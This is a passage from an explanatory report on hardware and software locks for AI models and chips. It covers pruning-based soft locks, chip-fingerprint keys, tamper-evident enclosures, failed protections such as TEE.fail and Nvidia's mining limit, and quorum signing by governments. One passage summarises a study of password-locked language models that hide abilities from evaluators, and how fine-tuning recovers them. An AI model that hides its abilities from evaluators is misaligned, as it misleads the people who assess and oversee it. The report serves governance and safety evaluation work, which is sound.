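Clifford and colleagues propose soft locks, which need no key. Operators often make a model cheaper to run by pruning it (setting its smallest weights to zero) or quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits). Chips differ in which of these methods they support. For example, Nvidia's H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the older A100 does not. A developer could therefore train a model to work in the form that suits authorised chips and fail in the form that suits others.

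To do this, Clifford and colleagues fine-tune the model with a modified loss. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are, and training tries to reduce it. Their version has two parts:

total loss = L(authorised form) + λ × (ε − L(unauthorised form))²

L is the ordinary loss. The first part rewards correct answers in the authorised form. The second part pushes the loss in the unauthorised form towards a high target value, ε, and λ sets the weight of this part. The paper uses λ = 1 and ε = 5.

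With the usual measure of loss, a value of 5 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.7%. Random guessing among ten answers would give it 10%, a loss of 2.3, so the target makes the unauthorised form worse than guessing. If that form still works well, with a loss of 0.3, the second part adds (5 − 0.3)², or about 22, to the total. At a loss of 5 it adds nothing, so it no longer pushes training to damage the model further.

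In the pruning tests, the authorised form was the full model and the unauthorised form was a pruned copy.

| Model and task | Unauthorised form | Full locked model | Unauthorised form, locked | Same form without the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ten kinds of object | 5% of weights pruned | 89% | 22% | 93% |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of object | 50% pruned | 93% | 10% | 87% |
| Vision transformer, ten kinds of object | 25% pruned | 99% | 10% | 99% |
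| BERT, positive or negative reviews | 50% pruned | 92% | 49% | 89% |
| BERT, grammatical or ungrammatical sentences | 50% pruned | 83% | 30% | 31% |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of object | 32-bit numbers cut to 8-bit | 90% | 25% | 88% |

In most cases the lock reduced the unauthorised form's performance to roughly the level of guessing and barely affected the full model. The grammar test is an exception, because pruning half the weights ruined the model even without a lock.

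The method failed when Clifford and colleagues tried to make a model work with 8-bit whole numbers but not with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The lock reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 47% in the authorised format, and switching to the unauthorised format lowered it by only another 6 percentage points. This is a serious limitation, because a developer who wants a model to work on one modern chip but not another may have only such small differences to use.

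A thief can also avoid the loss of accuracy by running the model in its authorised form. If that form is the full model, the thief only needs enough memory and computing power. If it relies on a shortcut that the thief's chips don't support, software can imitate the shortcut, but more slowly. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown on a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Processing a batch of prompts took 830 milliseconds instead of 436 when software imitated a pruned format, and 1,098 instead of 584 when it imitated 8-bit arithmetic.

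A thief would therefore need about twice as many chips. That might deter a small company that wants to sell access to a stolen model, but a government could easily afford it. The penalty could also be different for a usable model, because the speed test used a pruned version with 99.5% of its weights set to zero. Few language models would still work after that, and Clifford and colleagues do not report this version's accuracy.

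Adding a soft lock to these small models took only about one GPU-hour per attempt on average, and running the locked model on an authorised chip requires no extra computation.

### Hard locks based on a chip's fingerprint

Clifford and colleagues' hard locks scramble the weights with a key that the chip derives from a fingerprint of its own physical or numerical behaviour. This resembles ordinary encryption, but nobody has to install or deliver a key. In tests on a small image model, the correct fingerprint restored the original accuracy of 95.4%, and a wrong one gave 10%, the same as guessing.

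The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles that a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The rounding fingerprint uses small numerical errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two GPUs that do the same calculation in a different order can get results that differ in the last few digits. The third fingerprint comes from the chip's memory. When the chip powers on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing differences make the pattern distinctive. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

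| Fingerprint | How much there is to guess | What can share it | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | At most 20 bits | GPUs of the same model, and some related models | Under 0.1% |
| Rounding errors | Up to 2 bits per operation for one common type of operation | GPUs of the same model with the same software, and some related models | About 5% (estimate) |
| Memory at power-on | More than 256 bits | Only one chip, if the developer wishes | About 5% (estimate) |

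Twenty bits allow only 2^20, or about a million, possible clock fingerprints, compared with 2^128 possible values for a standard key. On the small image model, each guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time with ordinary encryption, so trying them all would take:

2^20 × 0.3 seconds ≈ 315,000 seconds ≈ 3.6 days

The same search through every 128-bit key would take about 10^38 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

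Clifford and colleagues slow down each guess by disguising the weights before encrypting them. Normally, a wrong key produces numbers that look nothing like a model's weights, so an attacker can reject the key at once. With the disguise, every key produces plausible weights, so the attacker has to run the model to test each key. This raised the time per guess on the small model to 1.3 seconds, and larger models would take longer. Even so, if each test of a large model took a minute on one server, 100 servers could try every clock fingerprint in about a week.

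An attacker may not need to guess, because GPUs of the same model tend to give the same count. A thief could rent one for a few minutes and measure it. Clifford and colleagues also published the fingerprints of many common GPUs, and found that the cheaper RTX 3090 and the professional RTX A6000 can have the same clock fingerprint. So this lock can restrict an AI model to certain kinds of chip, but it can't distinguish an authorised customer from a thief with the same kind of chip.

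Rounding errors have the same weakness. The final fingerprint is a long hash, but hashing cannot make a predictable input harder to guess. An attacker could collect the hashes for the likely combinations of GPU and software and try each one.

Software updates can also lock out lawful users. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, an H100's clock fingerprint changed when its software version changed. If a hospital updated its GPU software, its model might stop working. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating small changes in the fingerprint, but accepting more fingerprints would also make a correct guess more likely.

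The memory fingerprint is much stronger. It has as many possible values as a standard key, and the developer can use it to tie a model to one chip. Error-correcting methods can produce a stable key even though some cells settle differently each time. *RBNN* (2021), a design for small devices, uses the same effect to avoid storing a secret key, because many cheaper devices have nowhere secure to keep one.

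Clifford and colleagues' locks all assume that the attacker does not have the authorised hardware. A customer does have it, and could try to read the fingerprint or copy the weights after the chip unscrambles them. Clifford and colleagues write that none of their methods provides security by itself, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They intend the locks to supplement encryption and trusted execution environments.

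In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately make authorised chips different by ageing their circuits in a random pattern, then fine-tune the model to suit them. Accuracy was nearly unchanged on authorised chips but only 10% on unauthorised ones. This method avoids redesigning the chip, but the developer has to age every authorised chip. The pattern of ageing would also have to remain stable for years despite wear from ordinary use.

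### Locks that use only software

With some locks, the user supplies the secret instead of the chip. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) train an image model on pictures whose pixels they shuffle within small blocks, using a secret key. The user has to shuffle each new picture with the same key before the model can recognise it.

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a text prompt as the key. It redraws 95% of the training pictures with an image generator, in a style set by the prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and keeps their correct labels. It leaves the other 5% unchanged but gives them a wrong label. The model learns to recognise pastel drawings and to misclassify ordinary photos. Across six datasets, average accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 93.94% to 5.72%. To unlock the model, a user has to redraw each photo with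 the same prompt, image generator and settings.

This requires running an image generator for every picture. The key may also be easier to guess than a random number, because the range of suitable styles is quite limited, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the locked model is hard to unlock without both the prompt and the generator. But every authorised user has to know both, and any of them could post the details online with the model.

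*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023) cites an older approach called passport layers. The network calculates some of its internal scaling factors from a secret "passport", so a forged passport makes it less accurate. Researchers developed passport layers for ownership disputes in which a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model and claims to have made it. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) finds that locks on models are still much less developed than ways to prove ownership after a theft.

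For language models, the closest equivalent is the password-locked model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They wanted to test whether safety evaluators could uncover abilities that a model was hiding, so they tried to restore the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model without the password.

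On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, even when different passwords protected them. When no good examples were available, rewarding the model for its better attempts still often worked.

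This is good news for evaluators, but it means that a password is a very weak lock once someone has the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning may be unreliable when the hidden ability exceeds what any human can demonstrate. A password might then last longer, although an attacker who could recognise good answers might still unlock the ability by rewarding the model for them.

### Making a model resist further training

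Fine-tuning defeats password locks and can remove a released model's safeguards, so researchers have looked for ways to make fine-tuning fail. One proposal, cited by Clifford and colleagues, is the "self-destructing models" of Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, which aims to make a released model harder to adapt to harmful uses. A developer can pursue this aim while training the model by fine-tuning a copy on a harmful task, measuring how quickly the copy learns, and adjusting the original so that the next copy learns more slowly.

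The developer has to guess how attackers will train the model. They might use different data, change the size of each adjustment to the weights or train for longer. An attacker can try many combinations and needs only one to work.

Clifford and colleagues tried to remove their own soft locks, with varying results. About five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy of an image model locked against pruning half its weights, but fine-tuning never fully restored it when the lock was against pruning 5% or 25%. BERT recovered about as quickly as an ordinary pruned copy learned the task from scratch. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy without any training. A developer would have to test each lock against many attacks and could still miss one that works.

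The computation needed to train a new model from scratch limits how much protection a lock can give, because an attacker could train one instead of removing the lock. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP took 2,900 chips 100 days. If removing a lock took 1% of that computation, 29 chips could do it in 100 days. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but many companies could.

The same resistance could also inconvenience lawful users. If a model resisted all further training, the hospital couldn't adapt it to its own patients' records. A developer could instead block training only for certain harmful tasks, but would have to know in advance which ones. Teaching a model about diseases may also be hard to separate from teaching it about biological weapons.

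### Casual copying and determined attackers

Network locks are most useful when the person with the model has little reason or ability to break them. Clifford and colleagues suggest tying a diagnostic model to a particular MRI scanner, so that staff use it only with approved, calibrated equipment. The hospital benefits from such a lock, so it would not want to remove it. A lock could also stop someone who finds a leaked model online and expects it to work immediately.

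These locks can also back up weight encryption. With a lock such as *LLA*, the decrypted weights in a chip's memory would still be altered, so an attacker who copied them would also need the accelerator's key or a replacement for the locked layer. The lock adds so few operations that it could be worthwhile even if it only delayed the attacker.

A rival government that has the weights is harder to stop, because it has specialists and plenty of GPUs and can make as many attempts as it likes in secret. It doesn't have to recover the key if it can train the model to work without one. If any attacker publishes a copy that works without the key, other people can use it without understanding the lock.

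A developer also can't strengthen the lock on a file that someone has already copied, whereas an authority can shorten its operating licences or issue new firmware when researchers discover a weakness. Anyone who released a model under the 2020 design had no way to protect existing copies when Li and colleagues published their attack four years later.

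## Protecting the lock against tampering

Most of these locks must work on a chip that belongs to the person they restrict, which makes them much harder to secure than a remote server. A company can keep a server in a guarded building, monitor everything that reaches it over the network and fix a flaw as soon as someone reports it. The owner of a locked chip can take it to a workshop, practise attacks on spare chips for months and decline to install fixes.

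*TEE Anchor* (2026), which deals with physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. This helps a cloud customer who is worried about thieves, but not a regulator whose lock is meant to restrain the company that runs the data centre, because the guards work for that company.

### What has to survive an attack

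An attacker can open a lock by defeating the secret key, the logic that checks permission, the link between that check and the chip, or the protection against old firmware.

A stolen private key lets another machine impersonate the chip or decrypt any model locked to that chip. Petrie's embedded off-switches mostly avoid this risk because they need only a public key.

The checking logic has to keep running as designed. Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can defeat it on chips without suitable protection. A common defence is to repeat important steps and compare the results. Designers can also duplicate the whole checker. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three secure processors from different manufacturers, which would vote on each decision so that one corrupted processor could not unlock the chip. They warn that a single compromised processor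 might still sabotage the chip.

The embedded off-switches use much more duplication, with thousands of separate checks on one chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough, because experience with payment cards suggests each block would need extra circuits to detect induced faults and stop secrets leaking through its power use. The main version of the block has no secret to leak, but it would still need to detect faults. Even if every block tripled in size, 10,000 of them would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

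Even a reliable check is useless if someone can disconnect it from the AI chip. FlexHEG's secure processor is a separate part, which makes it easier for outsiders to audit, but a smuggler could divert AI chips before anyone attaches it. Petrie and colleagues mention pairing the processor and the chip cryptographically, so that the chip cannot run without its own secure processor. Building the processor into the AI chip would be even more secure, according to Petrie and Aarne, but harder to audit.

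The lock must also reject old firmware. An old version has a valid signature, so secure boot alone would accept it even if researchers had since found a serious flaw. Rollback protection gives each version a number and stores the lowest acceptable number in memory that the owner cannot reset, such as eFuses. The chip then will not load any version with a lower number.

This conflicts with another FlexHEG proposal. To protect owners from ever-stricter updates, Petrie and colleagues would let them return at any time to one permanently approved version with a simple rule, such as a maximum cluster size. Petrie and Aarne later pointed out that if someone found a flaw in that version, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation. An owner who wanted to break the lock would go back to the flawed version.

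### Enclosures that detect tampering

For decades, manufacturers have sealed cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that store and use secret keys, in protective enclosures. More advanced enclosures have a fine conductor in their walls, laid out in a winding pattern or a mesh. A circuit constantly measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature.

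A battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged. In Petrie and colleagues' design, losing battery power also triggers the alarm. They suggest several sensors that can each raise the alarm independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling just one.

Another approach derives the secret key from the enclosure. The chip measures tiny manufacturing differences in the wall's conductor and turns them into a key, much like the memory fingerprints in the previous section. Damaging the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that producing the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the chip uses it.

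A chip that loses its key stops working only if something it needs, such as its firmware, is encrypted with that key. Petrie and Aarne doubt that encrypting the firmware would stop a sophisticated attacker, because one employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy that would work on every chip of the same kind.

An enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. Large enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but a single breach exposes every chip inside. Technicians may also need to open them for repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

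Suppose one interruption in ten required someone to open an enclosure, and each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips. The 16,000 chips would fill about 222 racks, and technicians would open 47 of them in 54 days, so each rack would need opening about once every eight months. Every repair would give the owner a chance to tamper with the chips. Designers could instead seal in spare chips and leave the broken ones in place.

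### Erasing the keys or disabling the chip

When the sensors raise an alarm, the simplest response is to erase the secret keys. This protects a locked model, because the chip can no longer decrypt it or prove its identity to obtain another key. Petrie and Aarne add that the authority needs to know about the breach, and suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" message. Inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped sending it. An isolated data centre would need another way to report, since its chips cannot send messages out.

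Erasing the keys leaves the chip's arithmetic circuits intact, so an attacker who then bypassed the licence check could use the chip without a licence. For locks on the chip itself, Petrie and Aarne therefore want the alarm to disable the chip permanently before the attacker can reach the check.

One way to disable a chip after a tampering alarm is to use antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. Designers would scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip, and closing them would stop the surrounding circuits from working. This requires a new chip design. A simpler option is to add large capacitors to existing designs. These would charge during normal operation and discharge into critical circuits after an alarm. Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, a material that would burn parts of the chip, but they call it more experimental,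 and the earlier report raised safety concerns about it.

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues included permanent disablement in their basic design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* made it optional the following year. A false alarm that erases keys wastes the owner's time, but one that triggers permanent disablement destroys the chip. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per thousand chips each year would destroy 100 chips a year. An enemy who found a way to trigger the alarms might destroy them all.

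### What certification covers, and why AI chips are harder to seal

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for equipment that handles cryptographic keys, has four levels. At level 4, the device needs an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unprotected keys. It must also cope with voltages and temperatures outside its normal range and resist deliberately induced faults. A laboratory tests the device against these requirements, but a certificate does not show how much a government would have to spend to break in.

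In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although the manufacturers publish little about their defences. Researchers had extracted keys from an older IBM coprocessor, but through a software flaw that no enclosure could have guarded against.

Heat is the most obvious difficulty in adapting these enclosures to AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Petrie and colleagues calculate that if an 820-square-millimetre chip gave off 700 watts through a copper wall 2 cm thick, it would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. At 1,200 watts the same calculation gives 73°C, though the B200 spreads its heat over a larger area. The wall would have to be thin, or the cooling system would have to pass through it.

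Petrie and colleagues suggest circulating liquid inside the enclosure and transferring the heat to a second liquid at the wall. For air cooling, the wall could be a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor could detect changes in the foam's shape. High temperatures may also affect the tamper sensors' readings, which would make false alarms more likely.

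Power and data also need openings in the enclosure. An AI chip's power use rises and falls with its workload, so voltage sensors would presumably have to ignore large normal changes and still catch brief suspicious ones. An AI chip also needs fast connections to its neighbours, whereas a coprocessor mostly exchanges short messages. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and these fast connections as unsolved problems because both must cross the enclosure's boundary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on the high-performance chips used for AI training.

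AMD has announced a commercial product that moves some of this protection inside the chip package. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a layer of sensors that covers the whole back of the chip and stops it from starting if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. The protected chips have the same listed computing and data resources as the ordinary versions, so the sensors do not seem to reduce performance. But AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". It designed these chips for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, and they are not data-centre GPUs. Samples are due in the second half of 2027.

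### How existing protections have failed

Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors during the past two years, using both physical attacks and software-only attacks.

In 2025, two physical attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM defeated TEEs on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type, and Intel (2025) classed such attacks as out of scope. That October, TEE.fail defeated the protection on newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment that SecurityWeek priced at under $1,000, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to release a fix. In 2026, DDRop broke Intel's protection and, to a lesser extent, AMD's with a device costing under $200. Both companies again said the attack fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

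Software-only attacks need no special equipment, and AMD has fixed several of the flaws behind them. StackWarp could let a server's operator run code inside a customer's protected virtual machine, and AMD released updates for most of the affected processors before the researchers published, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Another flaw, Fabricked, let the operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

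*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more lasting failure. Researchers used software to extract the root secret behind an AMD server chip's attestation key, and a later update cannot undo the exposure of that chip's secret.

Attestation can also fail when the hardware is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that an attacker could divert a connection after the remote party had checked a genuine machine, so that the remote party encrypted its data for a different machine. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer releasing a decryption key would need to be sure that the key went to the chip it had checked.

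Intel and AMD decline to cover physical attacks. This is reasonable for cloud computing, where customers mainly fear intruders and dishonest administrators, but it is a serious problem for locks because the owner always has physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, but an owner has that too. *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness in how the processors encrypt their memory, which only new hardware can fix. The consumer version of Intel's SGX resisted this kind of attack, so future server chips presumably could too.

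The failures also affect Nvidia's confidential mode, because it relies on an Intel or AMD processor. TEE.fail showed that stolen attestation keys can be used to run AI workloads without any TEE protection (The Hacker News, 2025). A developer that encrypts its weights today and relies on attestation to release the key is therefore trusting the customer not to attack its own machine. That trust may be reasonable when the customer is a hospital with a contract and a reputation to protect, but not when it is a hostile government.

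Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the best-known attempt to restrict what people do with a GPU. In February 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. The next month, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver that removed the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. By May 2022, free mining software had restored full speed on later cards with a revised limit.

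Miners and software developers defeated this limit without a government's resources. A limit on training runs would also have to distinguish one kind of work from another, and anyone trying to defeat it would have much more to gain than faster mining.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, disagree with Ansari about how strong the protection needs to be. In 2024 they wanted chips to resist tampering even by states, so that rival governments could rely on the chips without trusting each other. Ideally, they wanted tampering to be technically impossible. Ansari would accept chips that show evidence of tampering when inspectors check them later, as in nuclear verification.

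Tamper evidence works well when a cheat needs many chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 sealed chips and secretly opens 2,900 of them, enough for the training run of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random and always recognise a broken seal, the chance that they miss every opened chip is:

(1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 5%

But if the state needs to open only one chip to copy a locked model's weights or falsify the receipts for a training run, the inspectors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of examining that chip.

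Petrie and Aarne warn that a company could also tamper with a few chips and hide the evidence by reporting them as lost, so inspectors would have to treat missing chips as suspicious. People have reportedly defeated some of the seals used during the Cold War, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with other measures, such as the cameras that data centres already have. A state that helped design the enclosure might also have built in a secret weakness. Ansari concedes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, because radiation makes nuclear material detectable at a border and AI chips give off nothing similar.

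Evidence of tampering would not deter a government that breaks an agreement openly. It can expel the inspectors and assign thousands of experts to unlocking its chips. An enclosure that disables the chip when tampered with would make the government lose some chips, but perhaps too few to stop it. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, the state in the example would have to attack 5,800 chips to unlock 2,900, and it would still have 94,200 left. Unless attempts almost always failed, the enclosure would mainly give other governments time to respond.

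The two sides are now closer than they first appear. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that tamper evidence is sufficient for verifying what a chip has done, and that chips need to disable themselves only when a lock must control what happens next. They recommend developing tamper-evident enclosures first, partly because they expect companies to develop stronger protection anyway to keep their weights safe. The standard should depend on what the lock is for:

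| Purpose | What an attacker needs | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing national rules on companies | Usually many chips, without anyone reporting it | Tamper-evident seals and occasional inspections |
| Checking that a state is keeping a treaty | Usually many chips, in secret | Stronger tamper-evident seals, random inspections and intelligence work |
| Restraining a state that openly breaks a treaty | Many chips, quickly | Enclosures that disable the chip and are very hard to defeat |
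| Keeping a locked model's weights secret | One chip, once | Enclosures that prevent even a single breach |

Companies belong in a separate row from states because a large conspiracy is riskier for them, although Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig the company's emissions tests. Protecting weights from a state is the hardest case. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, but by 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought it probably could, at a cost per chip they could not estimate.

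## Who grants permission, and the dispute over that power

Whoever holds a lock's signing key can open it or keep it shut, even if nobody can break the lock. People arguing about who should have this power often confuse tracking a chip with disabling it. Tracking only reveals a chip's location. An authority can use an operating licence to stop a chip, even without knowing where it is.

### Four possible authorities

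A developer is the obvious authority for a lock on its own weights, because it knows which customers it has approved and loses money if someone steals the model. But such a lock does not bind the developer itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, but each company made that decision itself and could reverse it. In July 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to pace AI development. A lock could impose a pace on a developer only if someone else held the key.

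The chipmaker has the easiest technical task, because it already signs the firmware that its chips load. But it would have to refuse licences to the customers who provide its income. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. If Nvidia had been the licensing authority, it would have had to decide whether allegations were enough to justify shutting down a major customer's chips. A chipmaker must also obey its home government, so a foreign buyer might see little difference between a licence from Nvidia and one from Washington.

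A national regulator can compel companies in its own country, where courts and legislators can hold it to account. Foreign buyers have much less protection if the regulator changes its policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. An ordinary export control takes effect before delivery, but if the chips also needed a new licence every month, a policy change could disable chips that customers had already paid for and installed.

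A group of states could share the power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the countries that produce the most advanced chips. They could require the chips to include a co-processor that needs a regularly renewed certificate, and withhold the certificate from smuggled chips. Starting a very large training run could also require several parties' signatures. These countries could impose such a system because they control the supply, but countries that only buy chips would have no vote.

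Scher and Thiergart mention that the other party to an agreement could sign the licences. Two rivals could then license each other's chips, and each would know that the other could retaliate against a refusal. But the rival with fewer AI chips would have less to lose.

### Three signatures out of five

Governments that distrust one another could use a quorum. Suppose five of them agree that a chip will accept a licence signed by any three. Each government signs with its own private key, and every chip stores all five public keys. The chip checks the signatures and accepts the licence once it finds valid ones from three different governments.

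Three governments can also block a licence, since only two would be left to sign. In general, if k of n parties must sign, n − k + 1 of them can block. Requiring more signatures from the same group therefore reduces the number of parties needed to block.

| Rule | Needed to approve | Needed to block | Keys the group can lose and still approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
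| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If a licence needs approval from a set number of governments, that many would have to collude to license forbidden work, or a thief would have to steal that many keys.

If two of the five governments lose their keys, the other three can still issue licences, but only if they all agree, so any one of them can block a licence. If a third key is lost, nobody can issue a licence again. The group could not then sign an update with new keys, because that would also need three signatures. It has to replace lost keys while at least three remain.

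A quorum also makes renewal more reliable than a single signer does. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of failing to sign a particular renewal on time, for reasons that have nothing to do with the others. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the renewal fails only if at least three governments fail at once:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With one signer, 5% of renewals would fail. If all five had to sign, the figure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

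The calculation works for power cuts but not for political pressure. A government that can put pressure on two of the others effectively has three votes, so the choice of members matters as much as the number of signatures required.

Petrie and colleagues would also let members use any update to change the list of signers and the number of votes required. The group could then replace a lost key, but under a 3-of-5 rule, three governments could remove the other two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a safer arrangement, in which every government must sign a change to the rules but a majority can extend the current rules for, say, three months. One government could then block a change, but could not stop the chips by withholding its signature.

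Requiring every signature also helps prevent secret exceptions. With a 3-of-5 rule, three governments could secretly sign a more lenient version of the firmware and install it only on their own chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a party signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. If all five must sign, a government that has not signed a lenient version knows that none exists, provided nobody has stolen its key.

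### Dividing a decryption key

Five parties can share control of a locked model in a similar way, by dividing the key that decrypts its weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone chooses a curve that starts at 7, such as:

y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Each party receives one point on the curve. Party 1 gets 12, party 2 gets 21, party 3 gets 34, party 4 gets 51 and party 5 gets 72. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three parties can work out where it starts. For parties 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is:

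(3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7

Two points fit many curves with different starting values. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

When a decryption key is split into shares, approving and blocking take the same numbers of parties as with signatures, but withdrawing permission is much harder. A signed licence expires, and the next one needs three new signatures. But once three parties have combined their shares, anyone who copies the complete key can decrypt the model without asking again. More complex methods let each party do part of the decryption without revealing its share, so nobody assembles the key, but the decrypted weights would still need protection.

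If three of the five shares are lost, the group can no longer give the model's key to new chips, but a chip that already has its own wrapped copy can keep using it. If three signing keys are lost, every chip that needs a licence stops working when its current licence expires.

### What should happen when permission lapses

When permission lapses, a chip could stop completely or fall back to minimum rules, such as the cluster limit that Petrie and colleagues would let owners return to at any time. Designers have to choose between these defaults in advance, because a chip can't distinguish a refusal from an outage.

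A complete stop is better than a fallback for making smuggled chips worthless, because with a fallback a smuggler could still sell them to people who wanted small clusters.

A permanent limit on cluster size would also weaken as algorithms improved, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after five years an exempt cluster of 128 chips could do what had once taken 4,096. That is more than the 2,900 chips in the earlier example of a 100-day training run. The governments could agree at the start to shrink the limit each year, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms would improve.

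The strongest reason for a fallback is that some interruptions will be accidents. The hospital with sixteen chips could keep running its model if the authority's servers failed, because its cluster would be below the limit. With a complete stop, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests storing encrypted backups of the keys in several places, which makes losing them less likely but adds more copies to protect from thieves.

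A fallback also protects owners if the rules become stricter without their consent, but it protects small users much better than large ones. The hospital would lose nothing by returning to the minimum rules, while a company training a leading model would have to break up its cluster.

The default also affects how governments bargain. Suppose three of the five governments refuse to extend the current rules. If the default is a complete stop, every chip halts, including their own. Three governments with few AI chips could use this threat to win concessions from the two that have most of them. If the default is a fallback to minimum rules, and those are looser than the current ones, three governments that dislike a strict rule could remove it by letting it expire.

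Petrie and colleagues mention an alternative to forcing updates. Chips with the latest rules would not work with chips with outdated rules, and might also not send them the most advanced models. Owners could ignore an update, but their chips would gradually be cut off from everyone else's. Petrie and colleagues are unsure whether this would persuade enough owners to update. It would have little effect on a developer with a large cluster and its own model, because that developer would not need anyone else's chips.

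### Surveillance

A lock can work without sending out information about its owner. The owner can load a licence from a drive or through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the secure processor would send nothing out without the owner's review and permission. The owner could also compile the firmware from published code to confirm what it does. Tracking is more intrusive in this respect because it is meant to reveal where the chip is.

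An authority that can disable chips could use that power to demand information. Scher and Thiergart note that it could renew a chip's authorisation only if the chip reports its activity or location. The owner could read the report before sending it, but would lose the use of the chip if they refused to send it.

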